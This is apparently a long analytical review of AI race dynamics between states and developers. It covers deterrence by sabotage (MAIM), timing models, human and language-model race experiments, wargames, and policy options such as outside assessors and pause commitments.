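The fullest argument that states would be badly informed is *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but these counts are unreliable guides to progress. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service and appear to be racing to build superintelligence. A better algorithm might bring progress without any change that satellites could detect. Senior American officials said they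 were surprised when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A breakthrough could also happen at any of a dozen or more laboratories, and faster than analysts can interpret it. A state that catches a spy in one of those laboratories can't easily tell whether the spy came to monitor the work or to steal it.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that well-resourced states can learn a good deal about rivals' AI projects because security at most laboratories is lax. This is an awkward basis for deterrence. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve its security, and better security hides a project from foreign governments as well as from thieves. Delaney therefore says that people who prefer MAIM to a race should not want developers to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. But poor security would also let a rival steal the model that MAIM is supposed to protect it from.

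Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the concern about mistakes by arguing that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a policy of sabotage makes false alarms more harmful. In the example above, B should attack whenever it thinks the chance that A is racing is more than 40%, because attacking brings a loss of 4 but prevents a loss of 10 if A is racing. If B expects to lose 40 instead, the threshold falls to 10%, and B would attack even if it thought there was almost a 90% chance that A was not racing. A state that fears its rival's project more will act on weaker evidence, and MAIM assumes that states are very afraid.

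### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest deterring "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this threshold is too late and too vague. Recursion might be complete before a rival could identify it and respond. A state could also approach it in steps so small that none seemed worth a confrontation. There is also not always a separate project to forbid, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming gets better at AI research too.

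Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. In their view, states can clarify their limits through continuing talks, and if the talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

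Events in 2026 support MIRI's claim that the line is blurred. OpenAI and Anthropic have handed research work to AI gradually, and at no point would a rival clearly have been entitled to act. This uncertainty also weakens the comparison with cyberattacks. Everyone would notice a national blackout, even if nobody knew in advance how the victim would respond, but a state may be unsure both where the line is in AI research and whether its rival has crossed it. However, the gradual change supports Hendrycks and Khoja on timing, because it gives other states longer to notice.

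### How long an attack would delay a project

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project but not stop it. Developers track a model closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, also criticised the plan. One of its main objections, which Mazarr's later essay restates, is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI depends on data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

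MIRI's paper draws on two tabletop exercises in which players acted for governments. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. For example, a project that needs 12 months of work takes 16 if an attack every six months destroys two months of progress. MIRI acknowledges that two exercises are a small sample, and their results also depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

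Whether sabotage delays a rival for long enough depends on the rival's lead. Suppose A is three months ahead of B. If B's attack delays A by two months, A is still ahead and is now angry. If it delays A by six months, B is three months ahead, and A has the same reason to attack that B had. Sabotage can therefore end the race only if the attacker also slows down. Delaney thinks China probably would, since a government frightened enough to attack an American project should also be willing to limit its own in return for American restraint.

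Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. A state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it may have no reason to halt. In the example above, A gets −3 if it races and B attacks, so A holds back only if an attack has at least a 77% chance of stopping the project. If being attacked is no worse than halting, the −3 becomes 0, and A should race if there is any chance that the attack will fail.

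MIRI concludes that a state would probably have to threaten punishment that goes beyond the AI project, which is much more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to race, because the rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might choose less alarming methods. This is a lower standard than deterrence, since a threat can slow a rival down without deterring it.

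### The race between attack and defence

An attack also has to arrive before the defence is ready. A simple timing model, originally designed for conflict between AI systems, shows when it will. The leader reaches some level of technology first, and the laggard reaches it after a lag $L$. From that point each needs a time $T_a$ to develop an attack or $T_d$ to develop a defence. The laggard's attack succeeds only if

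$$T_a + L < T_d.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes 4 months to develop, a defence takes 10, and the laggard is 3 months behind the leader. The laggard is ready to attack after 7 months, 3 months before the leader can defend itself. If the laggard were 7 months behind, its attack would be ready after 11 months, a month after the defence. The laggard can therefore threaten the leader only if it is less than 6 months behind.

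The leader can attack more easily, because it needs only $T_a < T_d + L$. Suppose both sides learn to build a defence in 6 months, and the lag is still 3. The laggard's attack now arrives a month too late, but the leader could attack after 4 months, when the laggard's defence wouldn't be ready until month 9. As defences become quicker to build, they therefore protect the leader before they protect the laggard. When neither side knows which of them is ahead, defence is the better choice in the model, because a laggard preparing an attack may be struck while exposed.

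Unlike the AI systems in the model, a government that already has cyber forces and missiles doesn't need to match the leader's AI before it prepares an attack. Its lag behind the leader therefore matters less than how long it takes to notice the project. If the government notices after 5 months and needs another 4 to prepare, it can act after 9 months, just before a 10-month defence is complete. If uncertainty delayed it by two more months, it would be too late. The leader may also have begun its defences before starting the project.

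A state that sees this opportunity closing has a reason to attack soon. AI Frontiers describes how fear of attack could reinforce itself, with each side striking early because it expects the other to. The model treats a successful attack as final, but a sabotaged state usually rebuilds and remembers who it suspects. This might make both sides less inclined to strike early.

MAIM's supporters and Mazarr disagree about defence. The supporters don't want states to harden their projects so much that others would feel threatened, because a project that nobody can disrupt can't be deterred. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and protect its AI facilities so that nobody expects a first strike to succeed. In the timing model, his approach makes $T_d$ smaller. That would be stabilising once both countries had finished building their defences, but until then the slower one would be vulnerable.

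### Whether the response escalates

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. Delaney thinks that fear of escalation might stop China from attacking at all. AI facilities are closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack meant only to slow research could look like the start of a war. Rehman and colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

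Hendrycks and Khoja think that disorderly pre-emption would happen without MAIM, and that an agreed ladder would make it less likely. They also expect views on acceptable conduct to change, as happened after the invention of nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are already common between rivals, but missile strikes on a civilian data centre would be a radical departure.

Sabotage at the bottom of the ladder can't send a clear message if it is secret. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early sabotage can send a message, but also that deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who attacked. A developer whose training run fails may blame a software fault, and even if it suspects sabotage, it won't know which government objected or to what. To be understood, the attacker would have to take responsibility, which makes retaliation more likely. Misunderstandings between the United States and China are also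 plausible. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, argues that AI has already brought them close to war.

### Adding a third state

Most of this analysis involves one state watching another. Suppose a third state, C, would also lose 10 if A succeeds, and would lose 4 by attacking A. One attack is enough to stop A, so B and C would each prefer the other to carry it out. If they behave alike but can't coordinate, each attacks with probability 60%. B is then indifferent between attacking and waiting, because it loses 4 if it attacks and has a 40% chance of losing 10 if it waits.

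When B was the only state watching A, it was certain to attack if A raced. With B and C both watching, there is a 16% chance that both wait and A succeeds. A still holds back, because racing is worth −0.92 to it on average. If a fourth state joins the watchers, the chance that nobody acts rises to 25%, and racing becomes slightly better for A than holding back. The watchers could prevent this by agreeing which of them would act, but that state would bear the burden of attacking and the risk of retaliation for all of them.

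Extra watchers also make mistakes more likely. If each has a 5% chance per year of mistaking an ordinary project for a dangerous one, and their errors are independent, the yearly chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% with one watcher to almost 10% with two. An unclaimed attack is also harder to trace when more states could have carried it out, so A might retaliate against B for something C did. C may accept this outcome, since a state gains when two of its rivals damage each other.

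Russia is the obvious candidate for C. Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. An agreement between the United States and China to slow down would not remove this danger unless it also reassured Russia, which has little AI development of its own to slow down in return.

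### How likely is it to work?

Delaney puts rough probabilities on the main steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would act, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months.

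That description understates his own estimate. He counts the second step as having happened only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and the first two steps together have a 42% probability. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. That leaves a 17% chance that China imposes a serious delay and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. The probabilities for the three steps are personal judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points gives a 39% chance that all three happen, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

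### Sabotage as a way to enforce an agreement

A threat of sabotage could also support a treaty. According to MIRI, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to agreements of this general kind, because wary states are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

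An agreement would ease some of the problems above. Inspectors could see more than spies, and the text could state a threshold. A government would also find it easier to justify responding to a breach of rules the other side had accepted. But MIRI points out that using MAIM to reach such an agreement is circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at things outsiders can already monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. States would then have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting both the size of training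 runs and dangerous kinds of research.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Semafor, the plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, asks the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, explains that AI research would become transparent and that many companies and countries could catch up with the leaders. No state could then safely break the agreement by diverting a large computing cluster to a sudden superintelligence project.

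In the timing model, letting others catch up would also shorten $L$, so more states could disrupt a project before its owner had finished protecting it. That would make sabotage a more credible penalty for cheating, but it would also let more states act on a false alarm. Plan A assumes that the most dangerous progress needs large data centres and scarce chips. If a small, hidden cluster were enough, inspectors might not find it, and then no state would know what to threaten.

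Researchers at RAND prefer to remove the threat of sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each watches the other closely, keeps up in AI and strengthens its own defences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours resilience over either winning the race or restricting it. Mazarr's proposal depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country control over the other. He adds that neither government seems to expect such a moment. If progress suddenly accelerates instead, the promise not to attack would matter most but also be hardest to keep.

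## Checking the predictions against experiments

Most of the predictions so far come from models whose players calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran a similar race with human players. Before collecting data, they registered the hypotheses that a higher risk would make people play more safely and that people's taste for gambling would predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis. Their other findings are more likely to be flukes because they come from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns after the data have been collected.

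### A race for two pounds

The players were volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each acted as a company racing against one other player. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps, and then saw the other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds.

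Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Each round also paid each player 1 unit if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player got 0.6.

Winners, but not losers, could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

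The table shows what a player could expect to earn if both players made the same choice in every round, followed by what participants did from the second round onward.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| **Average share of Unsafe choices** | **64%** | **56%** | **56%** |

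When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, so Safe is the better choice only if the rival is likely enough to play Safe too. A player needs to be 68% sure of the rival playing Safe when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% sure when it is 90%. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should therefore have made restraint much easier, but it made no measurable difference.

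Players could change their minds between rounds, which may be part of the explanation. Against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in a nine-round race wins the whole prize by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59. One Unsafe move is therefore tempting at every level of risk, although this doesn't explain why people made so many Unsafe moves.

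Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing the first results. It produced more Unsafe play than the other two, but the difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant once they controlled for players' backgrounds. They also ran the three versions months apart, and South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

### Responding to a rival

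The exploratory analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. It estimates the odds of an Unsafe choice, meaning the probability $P$ of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe. Let $R$ be 1 if the rival played Unsafe in the previous round and 0 otherwise, let $O$ be the same for the player's own move, and let $D$ be the player's lead in steps. Leaving out a constant and the controls for risk level and background, the result is

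$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 0.640R - 0.173\,O + 0.396\,OR + (-0.238 + 0.448\,O + 0.201R - 0.162\,OR)\,D.$$

When a player was about level with their rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by $e^{0.640}$, or about 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance to 65%. This is the best-supported pattern in the experiment, and it fits the argument that racing provokes rivals to race.

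The terms that multiply $O$, $R$ and $D$ together are interactions, which let the effect of one factor depend on the others. They matter most for the claim in the paper's title. The sum of the terms in the last bracket is the effect of a lead after each kind of round.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −21% |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | −4% |
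| Only the player played Unsafe | +23% |
| Both played Unsafe | +28% |

Falling behind encouraged Unsafe play mainly when both players had just played Safe. This effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also included each player's first move, and then only barely ($p = 0.048$). Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead played Unsafe more often. But Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so many of the leaders had favoured Unsafe from the start. The experiment therefore only partly supports the prediction that weak developers take risks while strong ones are careful.

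The response to rivals is also less certain than the figure of 1.9 suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that type of analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by only about 1.3, and the result was not quite statistically significant. They warn that one round's move may not have caused the next, because both depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

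### Four simple strategies

To interpret these patterns, the two researchers built an evolutionary model with the three strategies from *To regulate or not* (Always Safe, Always Unsafe and the copier that starts with Safe) and a second copier that starts with Unsafe. Players switch to a strategy that earns $d$ units more than their own with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how much earnings matter. Occasionally they switch at random.

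In the model, Always Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10%, and the copier that starts with Unsafe does best at 60%. At 90%, the copier that starts with Safe does best, because losing the race can be better than winning it. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, this copier stays half a step behind and collects 16.6 units in a nine-round race. The winner can expect only 11.8 units, since it has a 90% chance of losing everything.

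In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the model with $\beta = 2$. It predicted Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk, which was far from how people played. To match people's play, Fernández Domingos and Han raised the rate of random switching and lowered $\beta$ to 0.01, at which a player switches to a strategy earning 50 units more only 62% of the time. If all four strategies were equally common, about half of all moves would be Unsafe, so a noisy model that comes close to 56% isn't strong evidence that people use these strategies.

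### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the two-player game. The table compares the models' first five rounds with people's and lists the factor that best predicted each player's next move.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Lead or lag |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
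| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Geminis. GPT-5.4-nano matched people's average almost exactly but, unlike them, barely responded to its rival. Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, responding to risk much more sharply than people did. People also varied more than any model. When the researchers sorted the races into 11 typical patterns, people showed all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

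A language model can make a legal move without understanding the game, so the researchers first asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model, 685 test questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected earnings 17% of the time. These results are a good reason to check whether a model understands a game, but they don't show whether the seven models understood this one, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wasn't among them.

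Small changes in presentation also changed how models played. Showing Qwen the immediate consequences of each move raised its Unsafe play from 52% to 61%, though the estimate was quite uncertain. In several other models, changing an instruction to describe a very daring executive instead of a very cautious one raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. People's taste for gambling, measured before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played.

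Only two of the models raced in larger groups, always against copies of themselves.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% Unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as the group grew. This doesn't refute the prediction that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous, because the larger games also differed in other ways. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 0.33 units a round in a group of three but loses 0.2 in a group of five. A tie for first place is worth 33 units with three players and 20 with five, so players gain more by breaking it in the larger group. The instructions also got longer as players were added. The sample was small too, with only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk.

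Position had no consistent effect either. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the instructions described a daring executive, it played Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because the copies that played Unsafe more often had taken the lead by doing so.

### Experts playing companies and governments

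Simulation games give players far more options than Safe and Unsafe. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game first run as a free-form exercise in 2018. Teams play at least four governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, that compete to build advanced AI. Ross Gruetzemacher and his fellow facilitators reviewed 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Races often destabilised the simulated world. Players repeatedly made international agreements and then struggled to keep them, and cybersecurity and sudden crises often changed the course of a game.

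In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher says that who holds power in the United States is one of the biggest influences on how a race develops. Few formal models of AI races include anything like a change of government. He also says that online players "tend to lose interest or work on emails". This is also a concern for the experiment on Prolific, where 87 of the 471 people recruited ran out of time before the race began.

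These games are useful for finding moves and complications that a model has left out. They are much less useful for estimating how often something would happen, because the designers choose the available moves and the facilitators decide their consequences. Intelligence Rising also aims to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its organisers have a reason to notice games that end badly.

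RAND has run a larger series of exercises. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 two-hour sessions of nine crisis scenarios by October 2025. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders spent more than 1,400 hours playing them, or about 13 people per session. Not all the scenarios involve races between developers. For example, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants in total responded to a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus.

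*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, the scenario most relevant to competition, which RAND had run six times by then. Players advising the US president learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

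This is roughly what the race models predict for different levels of enmity and fear. But the players came with their own beliefs, and someone who already favoured a race might play down its dangers to justify it. RAND could test this by telling randomly chosen groups that the first country to reach AGI will keep its advantage, and telling the others that rivals will soon catch up. Six sessions are too few for this comparison, but 52 might be enough to show a large effect.

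### Applying the results to real developers

Participants in the human experiment competed for a £2 prize, on top of a £2 fee for taking part. People may gamble more freely with £2 than with a company's future. But company leaders have far more to gain, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, so they could be more reckless than the participants. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to how developers would behave.

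A more serious problem is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone. At a maximum risk of 90%, players could protect themselves by staying half a step behind. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, the player guaranteed 16.6 units would expect only 1.7. The experiment therefore can't show whether fear of a shared disaster makes people hold back.

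A player who fell behind could catch up only by playing Unsafe more often than their rival. Some might have slowed the rival down instead if the game had allowed it, as many participants in the sabotage experiments did. Real developers can also negotiate, make public promises and hide their progress, none of which the volunteers could do. The volunteers, whose average age was 28, played as individuals, while a developer's decisions involve managers, investors and sometimes governments.

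Every volunteer had a rival, so it is also unclear how much of their Unsafe play came from competition. Some may have just wanted the higher payment each round. Their tendency to copy a rival's last move is the finding most likely to apply to AI developers, since people also tend to copy one another in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. However, copying a stranger's move in a game is very different from matching a competitor's decision to skip months of testing.

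### Separating numbers from position

Comparing small races with large ones can't by itself show whether the number of rivals matters, because a larger share of players is behind in a large race. If nobody ties, half the players are behind in a race of two and four-fifths in a race of five. Players in the larger race could choose Unsafe more often because they have more rivals or because more of them are behind.

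An experiment could separate the effect of the number of rivals from the effect of starting position by assigning both at random. Each participant would face one rival or four, and would start one step ahead of every rival, level with them or one step behind, making six groups. The rivals' moves could be recorded from earlier human players, chosen so that rivals are equally reckless in every group. The payment for each round would depend only on the participant's own move, and tied leaders would get 50 units each, however many there were.

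Participants' first choices would be the most informative, because their own earlier moves couldn't yet have affected their position. If the number of rivals matters, participants who start level should choose Unsafe at different rates against one rival and against four. If position matters, those who start behind should choose it more often than those who start ahead, even with the same number of rivals. The effect of position might also be stronger in larger races, which would appear as an interaction between position and number of rivals.

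The researchers would need about 385 people in each group, or 2,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% Unsafe play. That is almost seven times as many as in the original analysis. A seventh group could race against a fixed target instead of rivals, to show how much of the Unsafe play depends on having a competitor. Repeating the experiment with a setback that wipes out every player's earnings would test whether people are more careful when a disaster is shared.

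## Choosing measures that reduce the pressure

Because the experiments don't settle how real developers respond to fear, falling behind or more rivals, it is safer to judge a proposed measure by which incentive it changes. A measure might reduce the number of developers, make losing matter less to them, give them more information about one another, make recklessness and sabotage less worthwhile, or hold everyone to an agreed pace.

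### Fewer competitors

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to merge. In their no-information case with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, five developers face a 60% risk of disaster. One merger lowers it to 50% and a second to 33%.

That calculation treats a merged developer as no stronger than either of its parts. Real mergers combine staff and chips, so the effect on risk depends on which developers merge. Suppose three developers with enmity 1 know that their capabilities are 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0. The leader is 0.4 ahead and accepts a 60% risk. If the two laggards merge and reach 1.4, the leader's margin shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If the leader absorbs the runner-up instead, its margin grows to at least 0.5 and the risk falls to 50% or less. The safest merger in this model also concentrates the most power.

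A merger may have backfired if the gap between the leading developers narrows, or if staff leave to start a new developer, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. A national project that combined the American companies could also look to China like preparation for a race.

### Less enmity

Losing matters less to developers if they get part of the winner's gains. In the no-information case with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, if the winner of a two-developer race gives a quarter of its prize to the loser, the risk falls from 50% to 25%. With five developers, the four losers split that quarter, and the risk falls only from 80% to 78%. In a crowded race, sharing helps much more if everyone can enjoy the benefit at once, as with access to a new medicine.

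A developer that gains a decisive advantage might refuse to pay what it promised to share. Shares that developers buy in their rivals in advance are harder to take back, and there is precedent for this, since Google already owns part of Anthropic. If developers praise shared benefits but won't sign a contract while the outcome is still uncertain, their promise to share is probably worth little.

A developer can also pledge to help whoever is ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Such a pledge is most useful from the runner-up, because the runner-up's enmity limits the leader's caution. If that enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader 0.3 ahead can raise its caution from 0.3 to 0.6. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, so a rival can't rely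 on its help.

### Outside assessors

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

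Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of an evaluator that could shorten the time before rivals learn of hidden progress, but publication delays lengthen it. In their example, the break-even lag is about 0.61 units of time. An assessor who spots cheating after 0.3 units and publishes 0.4 units later takes 0.7 in total, which is too slow to sustain pacing.

Amodei compares the assessors to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. He is right if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a credible report that a rival is pacing could be enough.

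The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also punish cheating without a government. Both pace until one breaks the agreement, and then both race forever. Carrying out this threat punishes the honest firm as well as the cheat, and the threat works only if both firms prefer pacing to racing.

METR showed some independence in November, when it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Longer redactions, slower publication or a loss of access after a critical report would suggest that the arrangement was failing.

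### Secrecy or transparency

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The findings differ mainly because of timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, developers choose their level of caution once and can't respond later. A weak developer can learn that it needs to gamble, or a leader that its margin is small. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, firms keep adjusting their speed, so a firm that sees its rival cheating can start racing too, and expecting that response discourages cheating.

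The models also differ in how developers are rewarded. In the older one, the first developer to finish takes the prize and the race ends. In the newer one, both firms keep earning profits until a disaster, so each has future profits to protect.

Developers that test their own models can only choose whether to keep the results private or publish them. In the 2013 model with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, publishing makes a race between two developers noticeably riskier but barely changes the risk in a race among five. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

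Assessors could avoid some of this conflict by publishing whether each developer is keeping to the agreed pace, but not who is ahead. Without an agreement, the main effect of detailed rankings may be to show the runner-up how close it is. If rivals shorten their tests or bring releases forward after a disclosure, openness is probably making the race worse.

### Higher costs for recklessness and sabotage

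In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, racing always earns a developer 1 more than going slowly, so an expected penalty above 1 makes going slowly the better choice. If a regulator catches half of all violations, the fine must be more than 2. If it catches a fifth, the fine must be more than 5, which exceeds the highest payoff. A company can't pay more than it owns, so better detection may deter racing more than larger fines would.

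Liability has the same limit, and courts impose liability only after the harm is done. By then, a company might owe far more than its assets are worth, or a disaster might have left nobody able to sue. Inspections before release avoid this problem.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed inspections modelled on those of the US aviation regulator. Qualified outsiders would test models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. But a developer could still use a blocked model internally, and much of its competitive advantage may come from that use. If companies start keeping stronger models in-house for longer, or training just below the threshold, the rule is shifting the danger to models that inspectors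 don't see.

Penalties do little to deter foreign saboteurs, but good security reduces what any attacker can gain. Repeated failures that a company can't explain would suggest that its security is inadequate.

### Promises to stop

In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they pause and quoting their companies' earlier promises. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces the letter.

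| Developer | Promise | Condition or later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause scaling or delay releases if its safety procedures can't keep up | Dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026 |
| Meta, 2025 | Stop development if a model reaches "critical" risk that Meta can't reduce | Meta assesses the risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Halt development at a "critical" capability until strong safeguards are in place | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

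Anthropic's reason, Kaplan told *TIME*, was that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. According to the magazine, the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders think the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

A promise to stop only if rivals also stop is easier to keep than an unconditional one, so rivals have more reason to believe it. But if every developer makes this promise, they can all keep racing without breaking their word. To prevent this, one developer has to stop first, or they all have to agree on a date to stop.

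Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the danger is now great enough to justify a company stopping alone. He argues that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced, but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

OpenAI's clause creates a different problem because one reckless developer can loosen the rules for a careful one. If each of four rivals independently has a 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards, the chance that at least one of them triggers the clause in a given year is 34%. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least know about it. Google DeepMind warns in its safety framework that its measures can protect society effectively only if other developers take similar ones.

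In August, shortly after making its promise, OpenAI treated Astra as having reached the critical threshold and restricted access to the model. Mowshowitz reports that Altman nevertheless intended to release it soon, and it was public by late October. The promise's main weakness is that OpenAI decides when its safeguards are strong enough, so the release doesn't prove that the company broke its promise.

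### The 2026 campaign for pacing

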